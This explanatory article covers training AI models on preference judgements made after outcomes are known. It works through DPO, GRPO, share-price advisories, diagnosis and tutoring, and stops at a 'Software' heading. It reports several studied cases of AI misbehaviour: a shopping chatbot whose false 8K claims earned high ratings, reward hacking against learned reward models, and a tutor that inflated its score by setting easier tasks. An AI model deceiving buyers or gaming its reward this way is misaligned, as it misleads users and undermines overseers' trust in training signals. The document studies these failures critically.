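# Training AI models on judgements made after the outcome is known

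## Judging an answer before and after its outcome is known

Developers commonly train language models by having a person or another model mark the better of two answers to the same question, then pushing the model being trained toward answers of that kind. This works less well when the question concerns the future. The quality of a forecast, recommendation or research proposal depends largely on what happens afterwards, so a person or model judging it beforehand has to guess. Training on hindsight judgements replaces that guess with a comparison made after someone has recorded what happened.

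Suppose a buyer asks a shop's AI assistant for a television with 8K resolution, and it recommends two sets in stock, listing 8K as a feature of both. The buyer picks one and gives the conversation five stars. A week later the buyer tries an 8K film, finds that the set cannot show it, and would now give one star. The assistant's reply has not changed, but the buyer can now judge it by what the television does instead of by what they expected it to do.

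The outcome here is any recorded event after the program answered that bears on how good the answer was. A foresight judgement is a grade or comparison that someone makes without knowing the outcome, so it contains a prediction. A hindsight judgement is one made by a person or model that has seen the outcome. The distinction depends on what the rater knows, so someone who judges the answer a year later without looking up the result is still making a foresight judgement.

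Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested the shopping case with 200 people recruited online. Participants received requirements such as 8K resolution and questioned a chatbot about items whose features they could not see. They decided whether to buy and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again. For a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, the average rating fell from 3.74 to 2.65. The regret rate, based on whether buyers kept or returned the item, was 64%. On a scale where buying nothing counts as 0 and an unsuitable purchase as −1, these shoppers averaged −0.16, slightly worse than if they had bought nothing. A second chatbot, trained on ratings given after a simulated result, averaged 3.69 before the reveal and 3.71 after it, with a regret rate of 23%.

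The two first ratings, 3.74 and 3.69, are the striking part. At the moment of purchase the shoppers could hardly tell the misleading chatbot from the honest one. (The experiment compresses the week into a single session, and nobody had to live with the television, so it probably says little about how strong real disappointment would be.)

Errors in the buyer's prediction would matter less if they were random, but the prediction comes partly from the reply being rated. A reply that exaggerates raises the prediction and with it the rating, so training on such ratings favours exaggeration. Liang and colleagues observed this during training, when simulated shoppers' satisfaction rose while the real value of their purchases fell. Once the buyer knows what the set can do, a false claim about it no longer raises the rating. But ratings made in hindsight are prone to outcome bias, the habit of judging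 a decision by how it turned out even when nobody could have known.

### From comparisons to a trained model

This kind of training starts with several answers to the same input, called candidates. Two candidates with the better one marked form a preference pair. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that relative judgements like these are often easier to collect than good answers written by experts.

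To get from marks to something a computer can optimise, most methods assume that every answer has a hidden score, its reward, and that the better-scoring answer usually wins but not always. The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model, after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. For answers A and B with rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$,

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

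If A's reward is 2 and B's is 1, this comes to 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Rewards of 102 and 101 also give 73%, because the second form uses only the gap between the rewards, so the reward has no natural zero. A gap of 0 gives 50% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. When two pieces of advice are both terrible, the comparison still has a winner and doesn't record how bad both were.

A preference model, also called a reward model, is a network that learns to supply these rewards. Developers often start from a copy of the language model and add a final layer that outputs one number. For each pair, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the marked winner. A gap of 1 in the right direction gives a loss of 0.31, and the same gap in the wrong direction gives 1.31, so the pairs that the network orders wrongly affect its training most. After training on enough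 pairs, the network can score answers that no judge has seen. This is especially useful with hindsight judgements, because the judge knew the outcome but the preference model gets only the question and the answer. It can lower its loss only by learning features of an answer that tend to come before a good result.

In the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model then writes new answers and the preference model scores them. An algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the language model to raise its scores. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting version, because the preference model is accurate only on answers that resemble its training data.

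Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does away with the separate preference model. Rafailov and colleagues started from the fact that, with the penalty in place, the ideal language model for any given reward has a known mathematical form. They solved that form backwards, for the reward. The reward of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ turns out to be

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x$$

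where $\pi$ is the probability that the model now gives the answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the starting version, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The last term is expensive to compute. But both answers in a pair belong to the same question, and the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the gap, so the term cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can apply directly to the language model. Say that training has made the winning answer ten times likelier than at the start and the losing answer ten times less likely. With $\beta$ at 0.1 the implied gap is 0.46 and the formula gives the winner a 61% chance. Training would continue to widen the gap, with more force on pairs that the model still orders wrongly.

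Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), works from scores and needs no pairs. PPO requires a second network, typically about as large as the language model, to estimate how well an answer ought to do, so that the algorithm can reward answers that beat the estimate. GRPO samples a group of answers to one question and uses their average score instead. Each answer's advantage, the number that decides whether training makes it more or less likely, is

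$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If four of sixteen answers are right, and right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all sixteen score the same, the question contributes nothing to the preference for one answer over another. *OR Else* (2026) lists group size and the diversity of the rewards among the factors that determine how informative the estimate is. Lambert writes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that developers often sample far more answers per question with GRPO than with other methods because GRPO relies on comparison within the group.

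DPO needs a ranking of answers, while GRPO needs a numerical score for each one. Some outcomes make scoring easy. For example, a predicted probability can be scored against what happened. Other outcomes, such as how a research plan turned out, may only let a judge say that one candidate looks better than another.

That verdict increasingly comes from another language model, usually called an LLM judge. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI, describes a careful use of such a judge to train a preference model for helpfulness. The researchers had an earlier model compare each pair of answers four times, shuffling the order because LLM judges can favour an answer for its position. They averaged the four verdicts, discarded pairs whose scores differed by 1 or less, and kept the winning and losing answers at similar lengths overall so that the preference model would not simply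 learn to prefer long ones. This left 66,000 pairs.

Those were foresight judgements, or at least judgements made without any outcome in view. To turn them into hindsight judgements, it is enough to add a record of what happened to the judge's prompt, alongside the question and the two answers. The resulting pairs have the same format, so the preference model, DPO or GRPO runs on them as before.

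### Opinions, checks and outcomes

A model can thus learn from someone's opinion at the time, from an answer that a program can check at once, or from an outcome that arrives later. *DeepSeek-R1* describes training that used the first two. For mathematics, a rule compared the model's final answer with the known one, and for programming contests, a compiler ran its code against test cases. The model's accuracy on a well-known mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with these rewards and no human demonstrations in that stage of training. For everyday requests, which no rule could judge, the researchers relied on preference models.

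They did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks, because they had found them open to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without getting better at the task. For the same reason, they used preference-based rewards in only the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in the last stage of training.

A later outcome resembles the mathematical check in that a rater's taste can't change it. But it takes time to arrive, and it is a noisier measure of an answer's quality. A correct proof stays correct, whereas a forecaster who gives a 90% chance of rain before a dry day may have given the best number available. An outcome also tends to cover only part of an answer. After a week with the television, the buyer knows whether it shows 8K, but this doesn't establish whether the assistant explained the options clearly. A judge who compares two whole answers with the outcome in hand still relies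 on opinion for everything the outcome leaves open, so I think it is a mistake to treat the verdict as a test result.

### How the idea developed

The idea of extracting a training signal after the fact predates chatbots. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) applied it to robots that learn by trial and error and get a reward only when they succeed. Early in training, almost every attempt fails, so the robot has almost nothing to learn from. The paper gives the example of a hockey player whose shot passes to the right of the net but would have scored if the net had been further to the right. The method therefore stores each attempt twice, once with the original goal and once relabelled with the goal it actually reached. In a toy task of flipping a row of bits to match a target, a standard algorithm could solve at most 13 bits without relabelling and 50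 with it. A simulated robot arm also learned to push, slide and lift objects from success-or-failure rewards alone.

The method keeps the attempt and changes the goal. This does not quite work for advice, because a shop cannot change the buyer's wish from 8K to 4K and count the sale as a success. Work on advice kept only the broader principle that information from after the event can train a model that will have to act before it.

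Preference training developed separately. Also in 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used the Bradley-Terry formula to fit a reward function to human comparisons. DPO followed in 2023. Researchers combined the two lines of work in early 2025. Liang and colleagues published their shopping experiments, which used simulated outcomes, in January. A month later, Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025), in *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, used real outcomes from Polymarket, a site where people bet on public events. They had two small models write a pair of forecasts for each of 9,427 questions, then ranked the forecasts in each pair by how close they were to the actual outcome. If the event did not occur, a forecast of 4% ranked above one of 8%. They then used DPO to train the models on the ranked pairs.

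The researchers tested the trained models on 2,300 later questions using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and answering 50% every time earns 0.25. Phi-4 improved from 0.221 to 0.200 and a small version of DeepSeek-R1 from 0.212 to 0.197, which put both about level with the much larger GPT-4o at 0.196. The most informative comparison is with control models that went through the same training with the rankings shuffled. The DeepSeek control did not improve, so the gain in the DeepSeek model trained on the real rankings seems to come from the outcomes. The Phi-4 control improved to 0.214, about a third of Phi-4's gain with the real rankings, and the researchers suspect that it had learned facts from the news summaries in the training material.

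*Hindsight Preference Optimization for Financial Time Series Advisory* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach from single probabilities to written advice on share prices. A language-model judge is given the following week's prices before it ranks the candidate pieces of advice.

*Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) uses "hindsight" in a different sense. It deals with robot control and similar tasks, where a labeller compares two recorded sequences of actions and the algorithm must work out how much credit each step deserves. Its example is a gamble that leads to a good state 10% of the time and a bad one 90% of the time, next to a safe option worth 0. If the labelled recordings contain many lucky gambles, the ordinary method credits the gamble for the luck and overrates it. Gao and colleagues make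 the reward of a step depend on the later part of the same recording, then average over the futures that usually follow that step, which lowers the gamble's estimated value. "Hindsight" in their title refers to an input to the reward function, whereas in the television example it refers to what the judge knew, and the preference model never receives the outcome.

Verma and Metcalf (2024) use "hindsight" in yet another sense in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*. Their method estimates which moments in a finished recording best predicted the rest of it, and gives those moments a larger share of the reward. Both robot-control methods divide credit within a recording that the labeller has already watched to the end, and neither uses later events to determine which of two answers was better.

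## The training procedure, worked through on share-price advice

Cui and colleagues' method, Hindsight Preference Optimization, starts with an image of a candlestick chart covering one share's last 20 trading days. For each day, the chart shows a block from the opening price to the closing price, thin lines extending to the day's high and low, and a separate bar for the number of shares traded. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, receives the chart and writes an advisory about the next five trading days.

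An advisory contains much more than "up" or "down". For one chart that climbs from about $157 to $176, the fully trained model gave a bearish outlook, with several sentences about shrinking candles and weak volume. It assigned a 45% probability to a rally that fades, 35% to a sell-off that then stabilises and 20% to sideways movement. It also listed a confidence of 0.65, a largest expected fall of 2.5%, and the events that would trigger or upset the forecast. Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had no special training for the task, wrote a bullish advisory for the same chart, even though its most likely scenario was also a rally that fades. Its largest expected fall was 3.5%.

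A program can check the word "bearish" against the following week's prices, but it is much harder to write a formula that rewards a well-chosen warning and penalises scenarios that contradict the outlook. Cui and colleagues therefore leave the grading to their language-model judge, with no human labels. The judge sees the next five days of prices and ranks several (K) advisories for the same chart.

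### What each training step contributes

Cui and colleagues took five shares from the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and cut their price histories into 1,395 windows for training and 365 for testing. The teacher was a model with 235 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and the student was a model with 4 billion.

In the first stage, the student trains on the top-ranked advisories and learns to imitate them. This teaches it the format and vocabulary of an advisory, which a small model might not pick up from instructions alone. Selecting by rank also means the examples are better than the teacher's average output, at least in hindsight.

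That last qualification matters a lot. Suppose the teacher's directional calls were coin flips and K were 4. In 15 windows out of 16, at least one of the four advisories would have the right direction, and a judge who could see the prices would rank it first. The selected advisories would then be right 94% of the time, although nobody had any forecasting skill. Training on them can't make the student that accurate. The student can learn only whatever features of the chart distinguish the weeks when a "rise" advisory was selected from the weeks when a "fall" advisory was. If there are none, it learns how often each was selected.

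In the second stage, the student writes new candidate advisories, the judge ranks them given the outcome, and the best and worst form a preference pair for DPO. Using the student's own advisories means training discourages mistakes the student actually makes, whereas the teacher's worst advisory might be something a small model would never write.

Taking the two ends of the ranking also gives the judge its easiest comparison, though a person may still disagree with its choice. *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2026) built its DPO pairs from a language model's scores alone, without using outcomes. A human expert then ranked 80 of the pairs blind. The pairs had been chosen for having the widest score gaps, and the expert agreed with the judge on 62. The paper also suggests that candidates may grow more alike as training goes on, which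 would leave the judge relying on subtler features that a person might weigh differently.

Cui and colleagues add an imitation term to the DPO loss. In its usual form the combined loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right) - \lambda \log \pi(y_w \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the chart, $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the best and worst advisories, $\sigma$ is the function that turns a reward gap into a probability, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the extra term. The first part depends only on the gap between the two advisories, so it can improve while the good one becomes rarer. Say that training halves the probability of the good advisory and cuts that of the bad one to a hundredth. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the implied chance that the good one wins rises from 50% to 60%, yet the model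 now writes it half as often. The probability has to go somewhere, and it may go to text that no judge has ever ranked. The second part of the loss charges the model for letting the good advisory slip.

### The results and the base-rate check

On the test windows, the teacher got the direction right 51.9% of the time. The student, about one-sixtieth of the teacher's size, reached 53.3% after imitation and 57.9% after DPO. A judge who saw the outcomes preferred the final student's advisories to the teacher's in 56.8% of comparisons, so the final student appears to beat the teacher on both measures.

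The appendix gives the figures needed to test this. Directional accuracy was measured on 235 of the windows, and the price rose in 68.1% of those. Predicting "rise" every time would therefore have scored 68.1%, ten points higher than the student.

A forecaster can score below the base rate and still have skill. One who tries to predict falls will miss some rises, but may still be more useful than one who never predicts a fall. The most informative figures in the appendix are therefore those that separate rises from falls. The student's precision, the share of its predictions that were right, was 68.0% for rises and 31.7% for falls. Its recall, the share of actual rises or falls that it predicted, was 72.0% for rises and 27.7% for falls.

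A forecaster who predicts a rise at random 72% of the time is right on 68.1% of "rise" calls, because 68.1% of all weeks are rising ones, and on 31.9% of "fall" calls. This forecaster catches 72% of the rises and 28% of the falls. These two recalls must add up to 100% because the predictions are unrelated to what the price does next, and the student's recalls add up to 99.7%.

The following counts are the percentages converted to the nearest whole numbers, and they match the published figures to within 0.3 of a percentage point. The numbers in brackets are what the lottery would produce on average.

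| | Price rose | Price fell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student predicted a rise | 115 (115.1) | 54 (53.9) | 169 |
| Student predicted a fall | 45 (44.9) | 21 (21.1) | 66 |
| Total | 160 | 75 | 235 |

The match is closer than one would expect even from random guessing, so its exactness is partly luck. With only 75 falls, the sum of the recalls has a standard error of about 6 points, so a modest skill could go undetected. Shares also tend to rise and fall together, so the 235 windows amount to fewer than 235 independent tests. The figures show no sign that the student learned something about direction, but they can't rule it out.

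### What improved

If the student's predictions carry no information about the following week, its accuracy depends only on how often it predicts a rise. If all three models faced the same 235 windows and none had any skill, accuracies of 51.9%, 53.3% and 57.9% correspond to predicting a rise 55%, 59% and 72% of the time, respectively. The whole improvement could then come from predicting a rise more often in a period when prices mostly rose.

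DPO can produce such a habit with no help from the charts. Take pairs in which one advisory predicts a rise and the other a fall, and a judge who goes by direction. If prices rise in 68% of weeks, "rise" wins 68% of these pairs, which the Bradley-Terry formula translates into a reward gap of 0.75. DPO divides the gap by $\beta$ and uses the result as an exponent. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the loss is lowest once the odds of writing "rise" have grown by a factor of roughly 1,900. Developers stop training long before that, but every step leads toward a model that always predicts the commoner outcome. (How often prices rose in the training windows matters here, and so does how much weight the judge gives to direction, so this is a possible explanation and not an established one.)

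Other work on chart-reading makes the explanation more plausible. In *Do VLMs Truly "Read" Candlesticks?*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave seven commercial models daily and weekly charts of Chinese and American shares and asked them to predict the return over the next 30 trading days. Accuracy on direction ranged from 49.4% to 53.5%. Adding the two recalls, as above, gives between 98% and 107% for every model and market. The models differed far more in their tendency to predict a rise, with Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly predicting 27% of the rises and GPT-5 mini 53%. Hu and colleagues found that most of the models did well only when a trend persisted.

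The fluent reasoning in the advisories is also weak evidence of skill. Across the graded windows, the student's predictions of a fall came true about as often as prices fell anyway. Its correct bearish advisory for the $157 to $176 chart is therefore weak evidence that it had picked up a signal the bullish models missed, even though the advisory cites specific days and volumes.

There is also a general reason why scoring on real price histories can't settle whether a model uses the details it cites. Wang (2026) points out in *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* that the patterns chart analysts look for usually appear at the end of a trend, so a model that reads the pattern and a model that merely extends the trend will give nearly the same answers. Wang proves that when pattern and trend are tied closely enough, no number of real examples that anyone could feasibly collect will distinguish the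 two models.

Wang tests whether a model uses the evidence in a chart by editing the chart. One edit turns a convincing breakout into a failed one by lowering the last closing price and shrinking the last volume bar, while leaving the older candles unchanged. A model that uses this evidence should change its forecast. Three openly available models gave identical probabilities for both charts in 86% to 96% of such pairs. Four commercial models changed their forecasts more often, but more than half of those changes were in the wrong direction. The charts did contain usable evidence, since a model that Wang trained for this task ordered 91% of the pairs correctly. However, one of the trained models had learned a different shortcut and forecast against the trend. Wang didn't test Cui and colleagues' student model, but the same edits would show with fairly little effort whether its remarks about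 volume have anything to do with its forecasts.

Regardless of all this, the student produces advisories much more cheaply than a model nearly sixty times its size, and a judge rates them at least as highly.

### What the win rate can show

A judge who has the following week's prices will tend to prefer the advisory that got the direction right. Suppose that it considered nothing else and tossed a coin whenever both advisories were right or both were wrong. The student's win rate would be

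$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{a_S - a_T}{2}$$

where $a_S$ and $a_T$ are the accuracies of student and teacher. With 57.9% and 51.9%, this comes to 53.0%. Direction could thus account for 3.0 of the 6.8 points by which the student beat an even split, and a habit of predicting rises is enough to earn them.

The remaining 3.8 points could come from better warnings, or from more realistic estimates of volatility and of the largest fall. Cui and colleagues brought in a judge to assess these qualities, which directional accuracy doesn't measure. If so, the student improved at something useful. But the points could also be due to chance, since the win rate has a standard error of about 2.6 points if it covers all 365 test windows.

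They could also come from the judge's own errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) measures these by counting how often a judge agrees with people, separately for the comparisons that people award to each model. A single agreement rate would hide a bias toward one model. Say that two models are equally good, and that the judge recognises 85% of the first one's deserved wins but only 70% of the second one's. The first model then gets 0.5 × 85% + 0.5 × 30%, a win rate of 57.5%, only because the judge favours it. Errors that fall equally on both models pull the win rate toward 50%. For share advice, the human labels would have to come from experts who had also seen the five days of prices. Even they would find it hard to tell a sound forecast from a lucky one.

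A win rate also only compares the student with the teacher, whose 51.9% is easy to beat when 68.1% is achievable without any analysis. A harder test would compare the student with one fixed advisory, submitted for every chart: outlook bullish, moderate volatility, a largest fall of about 2.5%, and a warning about heavy selling. If the student could not beat this advisory with the same judge, its charts would be contributing very little. Another useful control would give the student a chart from a different week and grade the advisory against the original week. If the advisory did equally well with the wrong chart, its success could not be due to reading the right one.

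### Whether the model could recognise the share

The advisories quote dollar prices, so the student could evidently work out price levels from the chart. The climb from about $157 to $176 fits Apple in the autumn of 2017. Fortune (2017) reported a record close of $169.04 on 31 October, and MacDailyNews (2017) reported another record close of $176.24 on 8 November. Record prices get news coverage, and language models are trained on news, so the training data of a model built years later may include reports of what Apple's share price did next.

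It is uncertain how much of this a model can recall. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes an experiment by Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, who asked a language model for specific economic and financial values from before the end of its training data. The model often reproduced them almost exactly, and neither masking the data nor telling the model to respect the historical date prevented this. Recall may be less of a concern for a 2017 chart of Apple's share price. In the tests for *ExAnte* (2025), a model's recollection of that price was close to the real one after 2021 but erratic before mid-2020.

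Hu and colleagues tested for recall by comparing two versions of GPT-4o, released in May and November 2024, on forecasts for the months in between. The later version did no better, so they concluded that it had not used its knowledge of actual prices. But a model's training data can end long before its release date, so perhaps neither version had seen those months, and this weakens the test. *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* (2026) argues more generally that failing to draw out a memory doesn't show that the model lacks it.

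The base-rate check is more informative here than any of these. If the student had memorised what happened in the following week, its calls would have been right more often than random calls, and they weren't. Recall of exact weeks therefore seems unlikely to have inflated the final accuracy. Vaguer recognition still could have, because a model that has learned that the company did well in later years might lean toward "rise" on every chart of it, which would raise its accuracy on these windows.

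Removing the price levels would be an easy precaution. Wang rescales every chart so that its first closing price is 100, and hides the share's name and the dates. The trading benchmark in *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) can hide the name, the date, both or neither, which lets researchers see whether a model does worse without them. It computes returns and volatility from the original prices, so the information that a forecaster needs stays intact. But the shape of a famous crash or rally can identify it even without labels. Testing only on weeks after the model's training data ends avoids this problem, but it changes the market conditions as well as what the model knows, so a drop in accuracy could come from either.

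### What the method assumes about a field

Cui and colleagues claim that their method extends to any predictive field where the outcome eventually becomes known. Share prices also meet several other conditions that the claim omits.

- One outcome grades every candidate. The following week's prices test all K advisories equally well, including those that nobody would have acted on. If the candidates were treatments for one patient, the medical record would show the result of the treatment that the patient received and leave the others ungraded.
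- The outcome comes within days. Old charts need no waiting at all, but the model may have read about them. New charts avoid that problem and cost a week each. In a field where outcomes take ten years, a developer has to choose between cases that the model may remember and a very long wait.
- The advice does not change the outcome. A few thousand advisories written for an experiment have no effect on the price of a large company's shares. A bank's advice to refuse a loan means that nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it.
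- The input contains something that helps to predict the outcome. The share-price experiment may itself fail this condition, since 20 days of prices could say almost nothing about the next five. The judge will still rank the candidates in such a field, and the training loss can still fall, while the model learns little beyond which outcome is more common.

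## Choosing a field: where outcomes are recorded and what they can grade

An exchange publishes every share price, so Cui and colleagues could be sure that outcomes were recorded. Most other fields keep less complete records. A developer can avoid much wasted training by first asking six questions about a field.

1. Does anyone record the outcome? Records that cover only some cases can do more harm than no records, because the covered cases are rarely typical.
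2. Does the outcome bear on what the answer claimed? A client can win a case for a reason that the lawyer's memo never mentioned.
3. How long does the outcome take to arrive?
4. How many independent cases are there? Forecasts for fifty towns under the same heatwave amount to far fewer than fifty cases.
5. Does the answer itself change the outcome, as advice to refuse a loan does?
6. Do people agree on what a good outcome is? A landlord and a tenant can read the same eviction ruling and disagree about whether the court got it right.

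The answers below are rough judgements about the usual case in each field.

| Field | Recorded? | Bears on the claim? | Delay | Independent cases | Changed by the answer? | Agreement on "good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Mostly for patients who had the test | Closely | Hours to months | Many | Yes, through later tests and treatment | High |
| Teaching | Yes | Next answer loosely, examination more closely | Seconds, or months | Many answers, few examinations | Yes, by design | Partial |
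| Software | Nearly always | Acceptance loosely, later faults closely | Seconds, or months | Very many | Yes, a suggestion steers the developer | High for working code, lower for style |
| Weather | Nearly always | Exactly | Hours to days | Fewer than the forecasts | No | High |
| Court decisions | Rulings yes, reoffending only after release | Closely for predicting a ruling, weakly for its justice | Months to years | Many, but they share judges and laws | Seldom for predictions, yes for advice on release | Low |
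| Customer service | Partly, since most customers leave no verdict | Loosely | Minutes to weeks | Many | Yes | Partial, since customer and company differ |
| Public events | Yes, if the question is precise | Exactly | Days to years | Fewer than the questions | Rarely | High |
| Research papers | Citations, yes | Loosely | Years | Many, but they share fashions | Yes | Low |
| Advertising | Clicks, yes | Closely for attention, loosely for sales | Minutes to days | Many | Yes | Partial |
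| Consumer advice | Purchases and returns, yes | Partly | Weeks to years | Many | Yes, people buy what the assistant suggests | Partial, since buyer and shop differ |

Weather comes closest to meeting every criterion. Teaching and software each have a quick outcome that is only loosely related to the claim being graded, and a more closely related one that takes longer to arrive. Developers have mostly trained models on the quick outcome.

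### Diagnosis

A biopsy or a scan can confirm or refute a diagnosis, and hospitals keep the results. Researchers already use confirmed diagnoses to train language models. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) describes using GRPO to train a model that lists possible diagnoses. The model earns the most reward when the known diagnosis comes first, and it also earns a reward for proposing examinations that fit its hypotheses. *TrustMed-RL* (2026) trains a model in simulated consultations. If the patient's file contains images and the model reaches the correct diagnosis without obtaining a specialist's report on any of them, it receives only base credit, so a lucky guess earns less.

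A prognosis can be scored numerically. When a patient's death is confirmed, the liver-cancer model in *Towards Precision Therapy in Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2026) receives a reward that shrinks exponentially as its prediction error grows. For a patient who was still alive at the last check-up, the record gives only a lower limit on survival time.

Other entries in a medical file can be mistaken for outcomes. *Locally Deployable Small Language Models for Emergency Department Decision Support* (2026) reports that fine-tuning substantially improved small models at predicting triage levels, specialist referrals and diagnoses. A triage level is a decision by staff, so a model that predicts it correctly agrees with the staff, regardless of what happened to the patient afterwards.

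The larger difficulty is that doctors decide who gets the confirming test. Researchers use the term "selective labels" when an earlier decision determines which cases have a known outcome. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from medicine, child welfare, hiring, student placement and credit.

Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, measured how badly this can mislead a model. They used electrocardiograms (ECGs), which trace the heart's electrical activity, from the emergency department of an urban academic hospital. Doctors there sent some patients for catheterisation, in which a thin tube is threaded into the heart's arteries to look for a blockage. The researchers trained three models on those patients to predict from the ECG who would receive a stent or bypass within ten days. The models' AUROC, the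 chance that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, was between 0.740 and 0.770, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

For patients without such testing, the researchers compared the models' predictions with major cardiovascular events over the next 30 days. The scores fell to between 0.381 and 0.478, so the models tended to rank patients who later had an event as safer than those who did not.

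The change in outcome could explain part of this drop, since not every missed blockage leads to an event within a month. But the researchers trained other models on patients from a Chinese hospital, using only the kinds of heart attack that show clearly on an ECG, and those models still scored 0.680 to 0.709. A model trained on unstable angina, a condition that can leave the ECG normal, scored 0.310.

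This example of the reversal uses the testing rule from Schubert and colleagues' simulation and assumes that 15% of patients have a form of the disease that an ECG can't detect. Among 1,000 patients with the most normal ECGs, 150 have this hidden form, and doctors test 122 of them because it usually causes other warning signs. Doctors test only 115 of the other 850, about 6 of whom have the detectable form. So 128 of the 237 tested patients are ill, or 54%. Doctors test nearly all patients with the most abnormal ECGs, and 45% of them are ill. A model trained on tested patients therefore learns to predict higher risk from a normal ECG than from an abnormal one, and a check that used only patients with test results wouldn't reveal the error. Among untested patients, however, 8% of those with a normal ECG are ill, compared with 45% of those with an abnormal one.

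A language model given the doctor's notes would have some of those warning signs in its input. That should weaken the effect, though notes leave out much of what a doctor notices.

Developers can't fill the gaps in the data by assuming that untested patients are healthy. *Diagnosing Physician Error* compares doctors' decisions about whether to test for heart attacks with an algorithm's risk estimates and with patients' later outcomes. Doctors tested many patients at predictably low risk, who did not benefit. They also left other patients at predictably high risk untested, and some of them later died.

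A sounder fix is to choose some of the tests at random. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) considers models that predict laboratory results so that doctors can skip unnecessary tests. When doctors skip a test because of a model's prediction, there is no result to check that prediction against. The paper's correction adds some randomness to the alerts doctors receive, then gives more weight to results from the kinds of patient who are seldom tested. If one in ten patients of some kind is tested, each of their results counts ten times. In simulations, this recovered the models' true performance.

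Old medical records also contain leakage, because doctors write up a case after they know how it ended. *ER-Reason* (2025), a set of test cases from emergency medicine, cuts off each doctor's note before the section on the patient's course and final disposition. It also blanks out the name of the diagnosis wherever else it appears.

### Teaching

A pupil's next answer is an outcome that comes within seconds and is easy to mark, but a tutor can get more right answers by asking easier questions.

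Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, used DPO to train a tutor with 8 billion parameters. For each point in a conversation about a school mathematics problem, they collected candidate replies from a human tutor and three language models. Each candidate's score was the average of GPT-4o's mark for teaching quality and the probability, estimated by a model trained to predict pupils' answers, that the pupil would answer the tutor's next question correctly. Pairing candidates whose scores differed by more than 0.1 gave 9,662 preference pairs.

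The trained tutor's replies had an average predicted success rate of 0.65, against 0.49 for GPT-4o and 0.45 for the human tutors. Its marks for teaching quality were almost the same as GPT-4o's. But these scores are foresight judgements, because no pupil answered any of the new questions. Even in the original conversations, GPT-3.5 played the pupils. The 0.65 also came from the same model that supplied the training scores, so the result mainly shows that the tutor learned to write replies that this model scores highly.

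In one of the paper's examples, a pupil has to find Chloe's profit on 50 dozen strawberries, which she buys at $50 a dozen and sells at $30 a half-dozen. GPT-4o works out the profit on a half-dozen and asks for the total. The trained tutor asks what $50 divided by 2 is. The predicted chance of a correct answer is 84% for the trained tutor's question and 59% for GPT-4o's. Scarlatos and colleagues report that the tutor raised this predicted chance mainly by setting more manageable tasks like this one. Breaking a problem into steps may be good teaching, but a pupil who can halve 50 hasn't shown that they understand profit. Two university students who compared the replies also favoured the trained tutor on average, but their rankings barely agreed with each other, with a correlation of 0.06.

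The TutorRL system also relies on simulated pupils. According to *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026), its reward combines the pupils' success rate on the problem with a language model's assessment of the teaching.

There is evidence from real pupils for the narrower task of choosing the next exercise. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a survey, describes a five-month trial in high schools that paired a language-model tutor with a reinforcement-learning system. The system chose each pupil's next exercise, adjusting the difficulty to how the pupil was doing. These pupils did better on a final examination taken without help than pupils who followed a fixed sequence.

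The examination there tested the system, while quicker signals guided its choices. Training directly on examination results would be much harder. If 300 pupils each receive a thousand replies from a tutor during a term, the developer has only 300 marks with which to grade 300,000 replies. Giving pupils a problem to solve without help a week after each lesson would measure learning more directly than their next answer does, and would still give the developer many outcomes per pupil.

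### Software

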